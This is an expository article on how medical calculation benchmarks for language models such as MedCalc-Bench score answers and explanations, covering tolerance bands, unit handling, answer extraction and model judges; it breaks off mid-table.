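# Grading answers and explanations separately in medical benchmarks for language models

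## What a benchmark record contains and which parts are scored

Medical benchmarks are fixed sets of clinical questions with stored answers. Researchers give the questions to a language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, and count how many of its responses match the stored answers. Some benchmarks, such as MedQA, are multiple-choice exams, while others require a number or a longer piece of writing. A response often contains an answer and an explanation of how to reach it, and the two can differ in quality. A model may reach the correct dose through an invalid calculation, or reason well but give the wrong final answer. Benchmarks often use answer-only scoring, which marks a response right or wrong from its final answer alone.

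MedCalc-Bench is a useful case because every item comes with a written explanation that is not used in scoring. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it to test whether language models can do the calculations that doctors do with clinical calculators. A clinical calculator is a formula or a points table, usually derived from clinical studies, that turns facts about a patient into a number. Doctors use these numbers to convert doses, support a diagnosis or estimate a risk.

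The first example in the paper concerns a 68-year-old man who came to the emergency room with weakness on his left side that had begun two hours earlier. The patient note includes high blood pressure, emphysema from heavy smoking and a fast heartbeat. The question is "What is the patient's CHA2DS2-VASc score?" This score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The reference answer, or ground truth, is the value the benchmark treats as correct, which here is 7. The reference explanation is the worked solution stored with it, and it goes through the criteria in turn. The man is between 65 and 74, so he gets one point and the total is 0 + 1 = 1. He is male, so the total stays at 1. The explanation then covers heart failure and the remaining criteria.

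A man of 68 can score at most 7 under the published rules, so a total of 7 implies that he meets every criterion that can apply to him: age, heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease and stroke. That total shows most of the working. A total of 3 would show much less, because several combinations of criteria add up to 3 and a model could reach it with the wrong ones.

### How Khandekar and colleagues built the dataset

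The benchmark covers 55 calculators, all listed as "popular" on MDCalc, a website that clinicians use for medical calculations. Of these, 19 are rule-based, which means they add up points for the criteria a patient meets, as the stroke score does. Each uses between 3 and 31 facts about the patient. The other 36 are equation-based and apply a formula to between 1 and 7 facts. In the paper's second example, which is equation-based, a 20-year-old woman swallowed about 150 grams of bamboo salt in a day, and the question is about her albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of acid-base balance in the blood. The formula takes sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate, then adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin). The reference answer is 19.25. Most equation-based calculators give a decimal, though three give a date or a length of time.

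For the patient notes, Khandekar and colleagues collected more than 180,000 public texts. Most were case reports from the medical literature, and most of the others were exam vignettes. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, and the stronger GPT-4 then extracted the values that the calculator needs. A note stayed in the pool only if it supplied every required numeric value and at least half of all required values.

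The extracted values were then reviewed by medical professionals, according to the preprint, or by one person with a medical background, according to the Khandekar and colleagues text in the conference proceedings. This difference affects how far readers can rely on the phrase "manually reviewed", because with a single reviewer nobody can tell how often a second would have disagreed. Code produced the answers after the review, so a clinician did not necessarily work out the score for a reviewed item.

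After this check, 34 of the 55 calculators had at least one usable note. For 10 of the remaining 21, all equation-based, the team generated notes from a template with random but plausible values. For the other 11, all rule-based, people with medical training wrote the notes by hand. At 20 notes per calculator, about 420 of the 1,047 test items are synthetic. Synthetic notes can be very short. Items on drug dosage average about 31 words, compared with roughly 530 across the whole test set, which leaves little to misread. The team also released 10,053 training items, which went through the same extraction process without the manual check.

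In the last step, the team produced the answers and explanations together by writing a function for each calculator that takes the extracted values and builds up a paragraph of text as it computes. Khandekar and colleagues give a full example for the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors use to judge how serious a bleed in the upper digestive tract is. The patient is a woman with a hemoglobin of 13 g/dL, which adds no points. Her blood urea nitrogen of 34 mg/dL adds four, her systolic blood pressure of 90 adds two, and her heart rate of 80 adds none. Melena (black stool, a sign of bleeding) adds one and heart failure adds two, for a score of 9. She has no recent fainting or liver disease, so those criteria add nothing. If a note doesn't mention a yes-or-no criterion, the function counts the condition as absent and adds that assumption to the text.

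This method makes grading easier because every explanation for a given calculator has the same form, with each intermediate total written out. However, the reference explanation is not an independent check on the reference answer, because the same function produces both from the same extracted values. If GPT-4 misread a laboratory result and the reviewer missed it, the item will have a wrong answer and a fluent explanation that agrees with it. The answer and explanation may also occasionally disagree. In the printed code for the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a woman with hemoglobin below 10 gets six points in the running total but three in the explanation.

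### The output record

The individual rows of the dataset are easier to follow with numbers in them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, print one about an 87-year-old man, 163 cm tall and weighing 48 kg, with a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The question calls for his creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, by the Cockcroft-Gault equation. The question also specifies which body weight to use; this man is underweight, so his actual weight applies. The sex factor is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. The reference explanation sets out the formula, goes through the inputs and finishes with the arithmetic:

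((140 − 87) × 48 × 1) / (1.4 × 72) = 25.238 mL/min

The row contains the note, the question, the reference answer of 25.238, this explanation, the extracted values and two limits, 23.9761 and 26.4999. The limits are 5 percent below and above the reference answer, and a numeric answer counts as correct if it falls within that range.

When someone runs a model on the benchmark, the evaluation script writes a new record for each question. The project's code repository, *MedCalc-Bench* from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), documents the record's fields. The calculator, category, note and question fields identify the item, and the rest concern grading.

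| Field | Contents | Helps decide Result? |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Answer | The final value from the model's response | Yes |
| LLM Explanation | The steps the model wrote out | No |
| Ground Truth Answer | The reference answer | Yes |
| Ground Truth Explanation | The reference explanation | No |
| Result | "Correct" or "Incorrect" | |

The paper's appendix defines Result as a comparison of only LLM Answer and Ground Truth Answer. The script then averages the results to get an accuracy figure for each category and for the whole test set. The record also contains the model's explanation and a worked solution to the same problem, but the scoring doesn't compare them. With a direct-answer prompt, which tells the model to output the answer with no explanation, the LLM Explanation field contains "N/A".

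This design is reasonable because a program can compare two numbers instantly, at no cost, and with the same result every time. Comparing two paragraphs takes a clinician's time or a second model whose reliability has to be tested. Khandekar and colleagues also describe passing the benchmark as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for using a model in medical calculation, not as proof of competence.

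MedCalc-Bench has kept its design as its audience has grown. Ye and colleagues describe it as the most widely used public benchmark for computing medical scores, and note that Anthropic reported results on it when launching its healthcare product in January 2026. They also estimate that at least 27 percent of the original test answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute from the patient note. The maintainers have since issued corrected versions. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) used the Verified version, which has 1,100 test items and a standard protocol that still scores only the final answer.

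### Sound explanations and faithful ones

Grading the LLM Explanation field requires deciding what makes an explanation good. The field holds the reasoning the model writes out, whether or not that reasoning produced the answer. This leaves two properties to judge, which people easily confuse.

An explanation is sound if its facts and steps are correct and support the answer. For the 87-year-old man, a sound explanation has the right age, weight and creatinine, the right formula with the factor for men, and arithmetic that leads to the number the model reports. A clinician can check all of this by comparing the written explanation with the note and the formula. A model judge, which is a language model used to grade another model's output, can also do this but makes errors of its own.

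An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, which can't be determined from the text alone. If a model had seen one of these case reports in its training data, along with the patient's score, it could recall the score and still write a flawless tally of points afterwards. That explanation would be sound but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model mistakes a man for a woman, calculates the score on that basis and writes that it did so. A doctor needs a sound explanation to check a particular result, while faithfulness matters more for judging whether the explanation helps predict how the model will behave with the next patient.

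### Four possible outcomes

If a grader checks whether the answer matches the reference answer and whether the explanation is sound, each response falls into one of four groups. Three of the examples below use the 87-year-old man, and the fourth uses the Charlson index, a points score for a patient's chronic illnesses.

| Answer | Explanation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Uses the correct inputs and the factor for men; reports 25.2 | Correct |
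| Right | Unsound | Takes the man for a woman and uses a woman's ideal weight in place of his own; reports 24.6 | Correct |
| Wrong | Sound | Adds the Charlson points for liver disease, as the rules require, but the reference answer omits them | Incorrect |
| Wrong | Unsound | Takes the man for a woman but uses his actual weight; reports 21.5 | Incorrect |

Answer-only scoring merges the first two rows into "Correct" and the last two into "Incorrect".

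For the second row, the usual formula gives an ideal weight of about 55.1 kg for a woman 163 cm tall. Using that weight and the factor of 0.85 in the equation gives (53 × 55.1 × 0.85) / 100.8, or 24.6, which is well within the limits. The weight is too high and the sex factor is too low, so the errors nearly cancel. The response in the last row makes only one of these two mistakes, but it gets a worse mark because its answer, 21.5, is outside the limits.

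An answer marked wrong can have a sound explanation, because the reference answer isn't always true. The Charlson example comes from Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of the benchmark's code, in which a misspelled variable name removed the liver disease points from every patient who should have had them. A model that applies the index properly to such a patient is marked "Incorrect". The same can happen when a calculator has several valid versions and the question doesn't specify which one to use. If a model instead works out 25.2 but miscopies it as 52.2 in the final line, the explanation counts as unsound even though every step is right, because the steps don't support the answer. A single verdict on the whole explanation would hide the fact that the steps were right. Step-wise grading records it by giving separate verdicts on the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer.

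The merging also limits what anyone can infer from a published score. The best result in the 2024 paper was GPT-4's 50.9 percent. At most 50.9 percent of its responses therefore belong in the first row of the table, but the share could be as low as zero, because any number of the right answers might belong in the second row.

Khandekar and colleagues examined stated reasoning only for wrong answers. They had GPT-4 sort the mistakes by their earliest cause: not knowing the rule or equation, extracting the wrong values, miscalculating, or something else. In a manual check of 200 cases, GPT-4 had chosen the right category 89 percent of the time. The sorting explains a good deal about why models failed. A later re-analysis of the benchmark, *From Scores to Steps* (2025), included right answers and found faulty reasoning behind many of them.

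## Choosing whether to ask the model for an explanation

Whoever runs a medical benchmark has to decide whether to ask the model for an explanation, which determines whether there will be one to grade. Khandekar and colleagues ran MedCalc-Bench with three prompts. The first was the direct-answer prompt. The second, a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, told the model to write out its steps and then give the answer, without showing it a worked example. The third, a one-shot chain-of-thought prompt, added an example that the team had prepared by hand for the same calculator, with another patient's note, a question, a step-by-step solution and the final answer.

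The code repository from Khandekar and colleagues names its prompt options `direct_answer`, `zero_shot` and `one_shot_cot`. Anyone who reruns these tests could misread `zero_shot`, which selects the chain-of-thought prompt with no example, because the direct-answer prompt has no example either.

### GPT-4's scores in each setting

GPT-4, the best model overall in the 2024 paper, answered 20.82 percent of the 1,047 items correctly with the direct-answer prompt, 37.92 percent with zero-shot chain of thought and 50.91 percent with the worked example. Newer models have done better, but the differences between these scores still help to show how each prompt affects accuracy.

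| Category | Items | Direct answer (%) | Zero-shot chain of thought (%) | One-shot chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 327 | 14.37 | 26.30 | 51.68 |
| Physical measurements | 240 | 34.58 | 71.25 | 77.50 |
| Dates | 60 | 38.33 | 48.33 | 46.67 |
| Dosage | 40 | 15.00 | 40.00 | 37.50 |
| Risk scores | 240 | 14.58 | 27.50 | 33.75 |
| Severity scores | 80 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 27.50 |
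| Diagnostic scores | 60 | 20.00 | 28.33 | 53.33 |
| All | 1,047 | 20.82 | 37.92 | 50.91 |

Asking GPT-4 for steps raised its accuracy from 20.82 to 37.92 percent. A language model generates its response piece by piece, so once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Accuracy on physical measurements more than doubled, which Khandekar and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4 had already learned those formulas. Accuracy on severity scores did not change.

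The worked example also shows the model which formula or points table to use. For diagnostic scores, asking for steps added 8 percentage points and the example added another 25, probably because GPT-4 had not learned the rules well enough. The rise from 20.82 to 50.91 percent is therefore not due to explaining alone.

Krohn-Grimberghe separated the two effects more clearly. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. Also adding instructions to extract the values and compute in steps raised it only to 82.0 percent. On a quarter of the items, the same instructions lowered the score of a newer model, GLM-4.7, from 85.5 to 84.0 percent.

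Asking for steps can also lower a score. Meditron, a medical model not trained to follow instructions, scored 6.21 percent with the direct-answer prompt but only 0.38 percent with zero-shot chain of thought. It reached 26.27 percent when the prompt included an example, so the low score probably reflects trouble following the instructions more than a lack of medical knowledge.

### Direct answers leave nothing to grade

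Suppose a model receives the direct-answer prompt for the 87-year-old man's creatinine clearance and replies "21". The reference answer is 25.238, so the reply is wrong, but many mistakes could lead to it. Applying the factor for women gives 21.45, misreading the creatinine as 1.7 gives 20.78, and misreading the weight as 40 kg gives 21.03. All of these round to 21, and an arithmetic error could also give 21. From the reply alone, the grader can't tell whether the model needs the right formula, a more careful reading of the note or a calculator.

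Omitting the explanation limits error analysis. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify mistakes only in the chain-of-thought runs, where there was working to compare with the reference explanation. In GPT-4's zero-shot run, 35 percent of all items failed because the model lacked knowledge of the rule or equation, 19 percent because it extracted the wrong values and 8 percent because it miscalculated. When the prompt included a worked example, these figures were 20, 13 and 16 percent.

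The increase in miscalculations may come partly from how the errors are sorted. The sorting counts only the earliest mistake, so an arithmetic slip is counted only if the formula before it is right. The direct-answer run has no such breakdown, only a total of 79 percent wrong.

When a chain-of-thought run is scored on answers alone, the explanation remains in the LLM Explanation field, and a researcher can grade it months later without running the model again. After a direct-answer run, getting an explanation takes a new run with a different prompt, and the model may give a different answer. It therefore makes sense to save explanations even when nobody plans to grade them yet.

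For runs in which the model writes code, the script in Khandekar and colleagues' repository saves the whole exchange in a field called LLM Chat History instead of LLM Explanation. A grading program that looks only for LLM Explanation would wrongly record that the model had explained nothing.

### Comparing direct and explained runs

*From Scores to Steps* lists direct-answer and chain-of-thought scores side by side for eight models, but comparing them can easily mislead because the scoring differs. A direct answer had to match only the reference answer, while a chain-of-thought response had to pass every check in step-wise grading by a model judge, including the one on the final answer.

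| Model | Rule-based: direct, answer only (%) | Rule-based: chain of thought, all steps (%) | Equation-based: direct, answer only (%) | Equation-based: chain of thought, all steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.20 | 16.52 | 42.26 | 38.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.53 | 26.55 | 46.59 | 43.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.42 | 23.89 | 7.99 | 34.61 |
| GPT-4o | 24.48 | 43.07 | 13.98 | 43.93 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores almost 13 percentage points lower on rule-based items when it explains itself, but this doesn't show that it gets fewer answers right. A direct answer is graded only on the total, while a chain of thought is also graded on its steps. If the model misjudges two criteria and the errors cancel, it passes with a direct answer and fails with a chain of thought, even though the total is the same. The two settings would have produced equally many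 right answers if about one in eight of the chain-of-thought responses had a right answer and a faulty step. That is plausible, since GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7 percent with answer-only scoring and 43.6 percent with step-wise grading.

Asking GPT-4o for steps did improve its answers. It scored far higher with chain of thought even under the stricter standard, which still requires a correct final answer and so, apart from mistakes by the judge, can only lower a chain-of-thought score.

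To measure how asking for an explanation affects the answers, a researcher should score the runs with and without chain-of-thought on the final answer alone, using the same items and the same tolerance band around the reference answer. The grade for explanations is a separate figure that only the chain-of-thought run has.

### Models that reason before they reply

When GPT-4 received a direct-answer prompt in 2024, it had to answer with no working beforehand. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before they reply, and a direct-answer prompt only keeps that working out of the reply. Qwen3 models can run with this reasoning switched on or off. With it on, they reason before giving even a "direct" answer, which may be why Qwen3-8B scored 42.26 percent on equation-based items with direct answers, three times GPT-4o's 13.98 percent.

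The same question arises with MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks led by Stanford University. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 35 benchmarks, including MedCalc-Bench, which they scored on the answer alone, without using the reference explanation. The prompt, given on the *Scenarios* documentation page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), asks the model to compute the value and to "Be as concise as possible", and ends with "Answer:". It does not forbid an explanation. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes a MedCalc-Bench entry as only a clinical note, a prompt and a ground truth answer.

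Krohn-Grimberghe reports that the best direct-prompt result on MedHELM's public leaderboard was 34.8 percent, which he lists for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedHELM's journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), describes models as consistently struggling with MedCalc-Bench. Three small open models scored between 1 and 9.1 percent on it.

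The difference between the leaderboard's 34.8 percent and GPT-4's 20.82 percent does not measure two years of progress on direct answers, because the leaderboard used a different prompt and a corrected version of the dataset, and its top models could work through the problem first. In that last respect, their runs are closer to GPT-4's zero-shot chain-of-thought run, which scored 37.92 percent.

This earlier reasoning can be graded only if the model outputs it. OpenAI's o3-mini does not, so Bedi and colleagues could not count how much text the model had generated. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) evaluated reasoning models on a test called MedR-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 put its thinking in a marked section, o3-mini omitted it, and some other models did not separate reasoning from answer, so the researchers told every model to summarize its reasoning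 step by step. DeepSeek-R1 then produced two texts that could count as its explanation, the thinking and the summary. Evaluators should specify in advance which text they will grade, though neither is certain to reflect what produced the answer.

The prompt does not fully control the reply either. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, that GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. A direct-answer run may therefore contain a few unrequested explanations. Their average grade should not be taken to represent the whole run, because a model may be more likely to explain itself on some kinds of question than on others.

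Models may also run code before they reply. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7 access to Python without telling them to use it. With the basic prompt, GLM-4.6V scored 51.9 percent and its successor, GLM-4.7, scored only 36.0 percent. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V silently did some of its arithmetic in Python. This is a guess, because the two models also ran through different software and GLM-4.7 answered only 275 items. A log of each model's tool use could have shown whether GLM-4.6V used Python.

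Warner and colleagues ran MedCalc-Bench without tools, where the average score across models was 43.9 percent, and separately with Python and a calculator for models that could use them. Anyone who publishes a direct-answer score should report whether the model could reason first and which tools it had.

### Reasons to use a direct-answer prompt

Direct answers are cheap to grade because a program can check a number for almost nothing. Grading free text costs more. Bedi and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4o mini on all 35 benchmarks cost at most $39, while having three model judges grade its free-text responses cost up to $766, about 20 times as much. Leaving out the explanation also makes responses cheaper to generate, but the saving is smaller for reasoning models because their hidden working also uses tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

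Short answers are also easier to parse. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation includes a sample benchmark of yes-or-no questions, in which the model may output only one token and the program checks for an exact match. An answer such as 25.238 needs more than one token, but it is still easy to find when it is the only number in the reply. A full explanation also contains the man's age, weight and creatinine, the constants in the formula and perhaps some intermediate results, so the program has to identify which number is the answer.

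Parsing can still go wrong with short answers. In early tests on multiple-choice questions, Warner and colleagues saw models choose the right option but lose the mark because of formatting. This happened more often with small models and with models fine-tuned on medical data. Their final grading program accepts the option's letter, its text or both, and removes leftover pieces of reasoning.

A direct-answer test also suits some uses. For example, a hospital might want software that reads a note and passes a kidney-function estimate to a program that checks drug doses. Asking for only a number is realistic if the model will return only that in practice, but not if a doctor is supposed to check the working before acting on the result.

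### How to record a missing explanation

If the prompt told the model not to explain its answer, a missing explanation is missing data rather than a failed explanation, because we can't tell whether the model could have given a sound one. For example, GPT-4's direct-answer run has an answer score of 20.82 percent and no explanation score. Entering zero would rank it below a model that wrote 1,047 explanations and got ten of them right.

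This error is easy to make. A model judge that reads every row would probably mark an "N/A" in the LLM Explanation field as a bad explanation. The evaluation script should therefore filter out the "N/A" rows before grading and report how many explanations it graded.

A model that returns only a number when the prompt asks for steps has not followed the instruction, and a benchmark can reasonably count this as a failed explanation if its designers set that rule before seeing the results. If the model wrote an explanation but the script did not save it, or a length limit cut it off, the evaluation may be at fault. Separate codes for "not requested", "requested but not given" and "lost or cut off" let readers tell these cases apart.

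## Matching a numeric answer to the reference answer

Because the model returns text, the prompt has to specify a format for the numeric answer. The grading program then extracts the final value from the response, parses it, converts it to the right unit and applies the matching rule for that type of answer. A mistake at any step can make a right answer count as wrong, and sometimes a wrong answer count as right.

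### Extracting the final value

The prompt should tell the model exactly where to put its answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked models to finish with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations for radiation therapy and medical imaging, asked for the value and its unit inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. A regular expression, a pattern for searching text, can find either marker.

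Models sometimes ignore the format, so graders need a fallback. Nusrat's program takes the last boxed expression. If there is none, it looks for an answer line, then for the last equation, and finally for the last number in the response. Taking the last number is risky in medicine. If a model reports an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, and ends with "58.5 mL/min/1.73 m², which is below the cutoff of 60", the last number is 60 rather than the eGFR of 58.5. Without the closing remark, the program might pick up the 1.73, which is part of the unit.

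*Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this risk for any match without an anchor such as "answer:", although a manual check of every item there found no such errors. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, reports how often each of its patterns supplied the answer. Any benchmark can log this to show readers how many scores depend on a fallback.

### Parsing numbers and dates

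Parsing converts the extracted text into a value the program can compare, but the search pattern may already have lost part of the number. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small models as agents, gives a pattern that accepts digits and an optional decimal part but not a minus sign, so it would return 4 for a clinical answer of −4. Thousands separators and percentages also need rules, since one model may write 1.5 percent and another 0.015.

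A program that compares dates as text can mark correct answers wrong. MedCalc-Bench stores dates as MM/DD/YY, so the program must convert "March 4, 2024" to a calendar date before it can match it to 03/04/24. Gestational age has its own format, such as 17 weeks and 4 days. An answer of "123 days" is the same length of time, but it passes only if the parser can convert it.

### Converting units

Khandekar and colleagues store each reference answer without a unit and rely on the question to specify one. This works only if the question and the stored answer use the same unit. *From Scores to Steps* describes a mismatch in the calculator that uses the Bazett formula to find QTc, an interval on the heart tracing corrected for heart rate. The question asked for seconds, but the reference answers were in milliseconds. For a patient with a QTc of 420 milliseconds, the correct answer of 0.42 would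 fall far outside the tolerance band of 399 to 441, while 420, which is in the wrong unit, would pass. The researchers removed every item for this calculator.

Storing the unit with the reference answer prevents this, because the program can then convert the model's answer before comparing the two. Nusrat's grader converts units with a software library. It also treats the gray and the sievert as different quantities, although both are joules per kilogram and a check of dimensions alone would accept one in place of the other.

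A general unit-conversion library is not enough for laboratory values, because converting mg/dL to mmol/L depends on the substance. For example, 215 mg/dL is about 5.6 mmol/L for cholesterol but 11.9 for glucose. The units in the patient note can also conflict with those in the reference answer. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 items that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking got wrong even with the formula in the prompt, and attributed four of them to such conflicts.

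### Exact matches and the 5 percent band

MedCalc-Bench's 5 percent band applies only to decimal values from equation-based calculators. Rule-based scores, dates and gestational age need an exact match. If a is the model's answer and t is the reference answer, a decimal answer passes when

|a − t| ≤ 0.05|t|

An exact match makes sense for scores because points come in whole numbers, and a 5 percent allowance on a score of 40 would accept a two-point error. The program should still compare values rather than strings, so that 7 and 7.0 match.

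The absolute value bars around t on the right-hand side are easy to leave out. Khandekar and colleagues instead set the lower and upper limits at 95 and 105 percent of the reference answer, which is the same rule only for positive values. For t = −4, an answer would have to be at least −3.8 and at most −4.2 to pass, which is impossible, so even the reference answer fails.

Negative values are not unusual in medicine. The delta gap, for example, is the anion gap minus 12, so it is negative whenever the anion gap is under 12. *From Scores to Steps* excluded the affected items, about 4 percent of the test set. Its text reports 45 items, but the accompanying list has 46 row numbers. Using the formula above fixes the problem, as does putting the two limits in ascending order before comparing.

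A simple test, submitting every reference answer to the grader and checking that it passes, would have exposed the bug. Nusrat did this with 15,000 items, and the grader accepted all of them. He also tested 9,000 answers at 0.9 times the permitted distance from the reference answer, all of which the grader accepted, and 9,000 at 1.1 times that distance, all of which it rejected. Submitting the reference answers would have missed the QTc problem, because the reference value of 420 matches itself. Catching that problem requires a test answer in the unit the question asks for.

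A purely relative band also breaks down near zero. If the reference answer is 0, only 0 passes. If a delta gap is 0.2 mEq/L, an answer of 0.3 fails, although a tenth of a unit has no clinical meaning. Adding a minimum absolute tolerance c, in the unit of the quantity, solves this:

|a − t| ≤ max(0.05|t|, c)

*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on biological data, sets the type and size of the tolerance separately for each value. In one example, the reference answer is 1,374,915 cells and the tolerance is 50 cells, to allow for reasonable differences in the order of filtering steps. A 5% tolerance would allow a difference of almost 69,000 cells.

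### Choosing the width of the band

A 5% tolerance can be too generous. Suppose a patient's true eGFR is 61 and the model answers 58.5. The difference is 2.5 and the limit is 3.05, so the answer counts as correct. But an eGFR below 60 for more than three months is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease, and the two values fall on opposite sides of that threshold. In one corrected-sodium item, an answer calculated with the wrong formula also falls within the tolerance.

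*From Scores to Steps* proposes a stricter rule, which it credits to MDCalc. The tolerance depends on how many decimal places the model reports, up to two. An answer of 10.65 must be within 0.005 of the correct value, and an answer of 10.7 must be within 0.05. Under this rule, 58.5 rightly fails against 61.

The strict rule also fails answers that no doctor would object to. For the 87-year-old man whose creatinine clearance is 25.238 mL/min, the denominator of the formula is 1.4 × 72 = 100.8. A model that rounds this to 101 gets 25.19. The error is about 0.2 percent, or 0.048 mL/min, but the answer fails because the tolerance is 0.005. If the model had rounded its result to 25.2, it would have passed, because the tolerance would have grown to 0.05, so the rule can penalize a model for reporting an extra digit.

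The inputs don't justify that much precision. A creatinine printed as 1.4 could be anything from 1.35 to 1.45, which alone could put the man's clearance anywhere from about 24.4 to 26.2. A tolerance of 0.005 is a reasonable test of arithmetic, but it does little to show whether the answer is good enough to use.

The published prompts in *From Scores to Steps* don't apply the strict rule consistently either. The prompt for grading final answers allows "rounding to the nearest integer and reasonable computational deviations". A model judge that followed it would accept 25 for 25.238 and would have to decide what counts as reasonable. Anyone reproducing the scores needs the prompt as well as the rule.

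Nusrat chose the width by measuring how much harmless rounding changes the answer. For each type of calculation and level of difficulty, he took 300 items and randomly shifted every decimal input by up to 0.05 percent. He did this 20 times per item and recorded the largest change in the answer. He then took the 99th percentile of these changes, added an allowance for rounding the final answer, and picked the narrowest band that covered the total, choosing from a list that ran from 0.2 to 5 percent. The result was 1 percent for most calculations. He widened one band to 2 percent because solvers have to compute and round distances along the way, which the procedure had not included.

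A similar procedure would suit clinical calculators, since a 5 percent error means something different for a body mass index than for a drug dose. However, a narrower band would fail more answers with small calculation errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models often get logarithms and exponents slightly wrong, enough to miss even the 5 percent band. Publishing accuracy at two widths, such as 1 and 5 percent, would let readers see how many answers are close but not exact.

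For calculators with an accepted clinical cutoff, the program can also record whether the answer and the reference answer fall on the same side of it. This works better as an additional figure than as a condition for passing, because such a condition would reject an eGFR of 59.9 when the reference answer is 60.1.

Some benchmarks allow no tolerance unless an item states one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, accepts 25.76 for 25.7600 but rejects 0.12 for 0.125 by default. This works if the question specifies how many digits to give, but otherwise the score partly measures how the model rounds.

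### Ranges, abstentions and missing answers

Some responses, such as "20 to 30 mL/min", contain no single value to compare. The simplest policy is Nusrat's, which marks ranges and lists of alternatives wrong. Other policies are easy to exploit. For the 87-year-old man, a grader that took the midpoint would accept "0 to 50", and one that took the last number would accept "5 to 25". An answer such as "about 25" gives one value, so the usual rule can handle it.

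A model may also decline to answer, perhaps because the note doesn't give the patient's height. *Probing Memes in LLMs* uses a separate category, "Not Attempted", for some of its questions, but gives no credit for it. Giving no credit is unfair when the note lacks the information. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such items, changing the reference answer to "N/A" and telling the model in the prompt that abstaining is sometimes correct. A model that always abstained would then get all these items right, so benchmarks should report accuracy on answerable and unanswerable items separately.

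Technical failures need their own labels, just as missing explanations do. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models on math problems, separates wrong answers from extraction failures, where the response contains no usable answer, and from hard failures, such as timeouts or crashes. All three count as incorrect, but the labels show what went wrong.

Counting missing and incomplete responses as wrong can lower a model's score. In *MedPhysBench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 90.0 percent of 300 calculation items correctly. The provider's filter returned a policy notice instead of an answer for 15 items, and another 11 responses broke off early. Of the 274 completed responses, 98.5 percent were correct. The 90.0 percent score is the relevant one for a hospital that would use the same service, while the 98.5 percent score is a better guide to the model's ability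 to calculate.

*ABCD* picks an option at random when a model gives no answer. On a question with ten options, this earns the model a tenth of a point on average. An open numeric question has no list of options, so the grader has to mark a missing answer incorrect or leave it out of the calculation.

### The chance of a lucky answer

When a scale is short, a model can easily match the reference answer exactly by luck. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, runs from 0 to 5, so a random guess is right one time in six. Always giving the most common score does at least as well. On MedCalc-Bench's diagnostic scores, the small model Llama 3-8B got 25 percent right with the direct-answer prompt, compared with 10.7 percent on laboratory calculations. Guessing may explain part of that difference, though the diagnostic category has only 60 items.

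Decimal answers have the same problem if patients' values cluster. A program that always answered 140 mEq/L for blood sodium would be within 5 percent of every true value from 133.4 to 147.3, which covers the whole normal range. Nusrat measured this by finding the best constant answer on 500 items and scoring it on 500 others. The constant passed at most 8 percent of the time for every kind of item except the hardest version of a beam calibration task, where the true values vary so little that it passed 29 percent of the time. Four models got between 5 and 13 of 20 such items right, so the lower scores are no better than the constant's.

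PMC-LLaMA, an older medical model, scored 0.00 percent in every category of MedCalc-Bench with both prompts that lacked a worked example. The test set includes 380 rule-based items, and random guesses within the right scales should have got some of them right. GPT-4 classified the errors and attributed 96 percent of the chain-of-thought failures to missing knowledge, but a score of zero suggests that the model often didn't produce a usable number. Its score rose to 6.97 percent when the prompt included an example.

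### Regular expressions and model judges

Grading with regular expressions can badly underestimate a model's accuracy. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 models on 15 general benchmarks and compared pattern-based grading with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5 percent of the time. On open-ended math, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 broke the required format in more than 60 percent of its responses. Its measured accuracy was 30.4 percentage points too low, and failures to parse the answer accounted for 29.0 of those points. This lowered its rank among the 36 models by about 13 places.

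The study also compared the patterns with two model judges. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and the other was a much smaller model that the researchers had trained only to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. The table shows how often each method judged answers correctly on five sets of math problems.

| Benchmark | Regular expression (%) | Qwen3-14B as judge (%) | Small trained judge (%) |
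|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| ASDiv | 89.2 | 97.8 | 95.1 |
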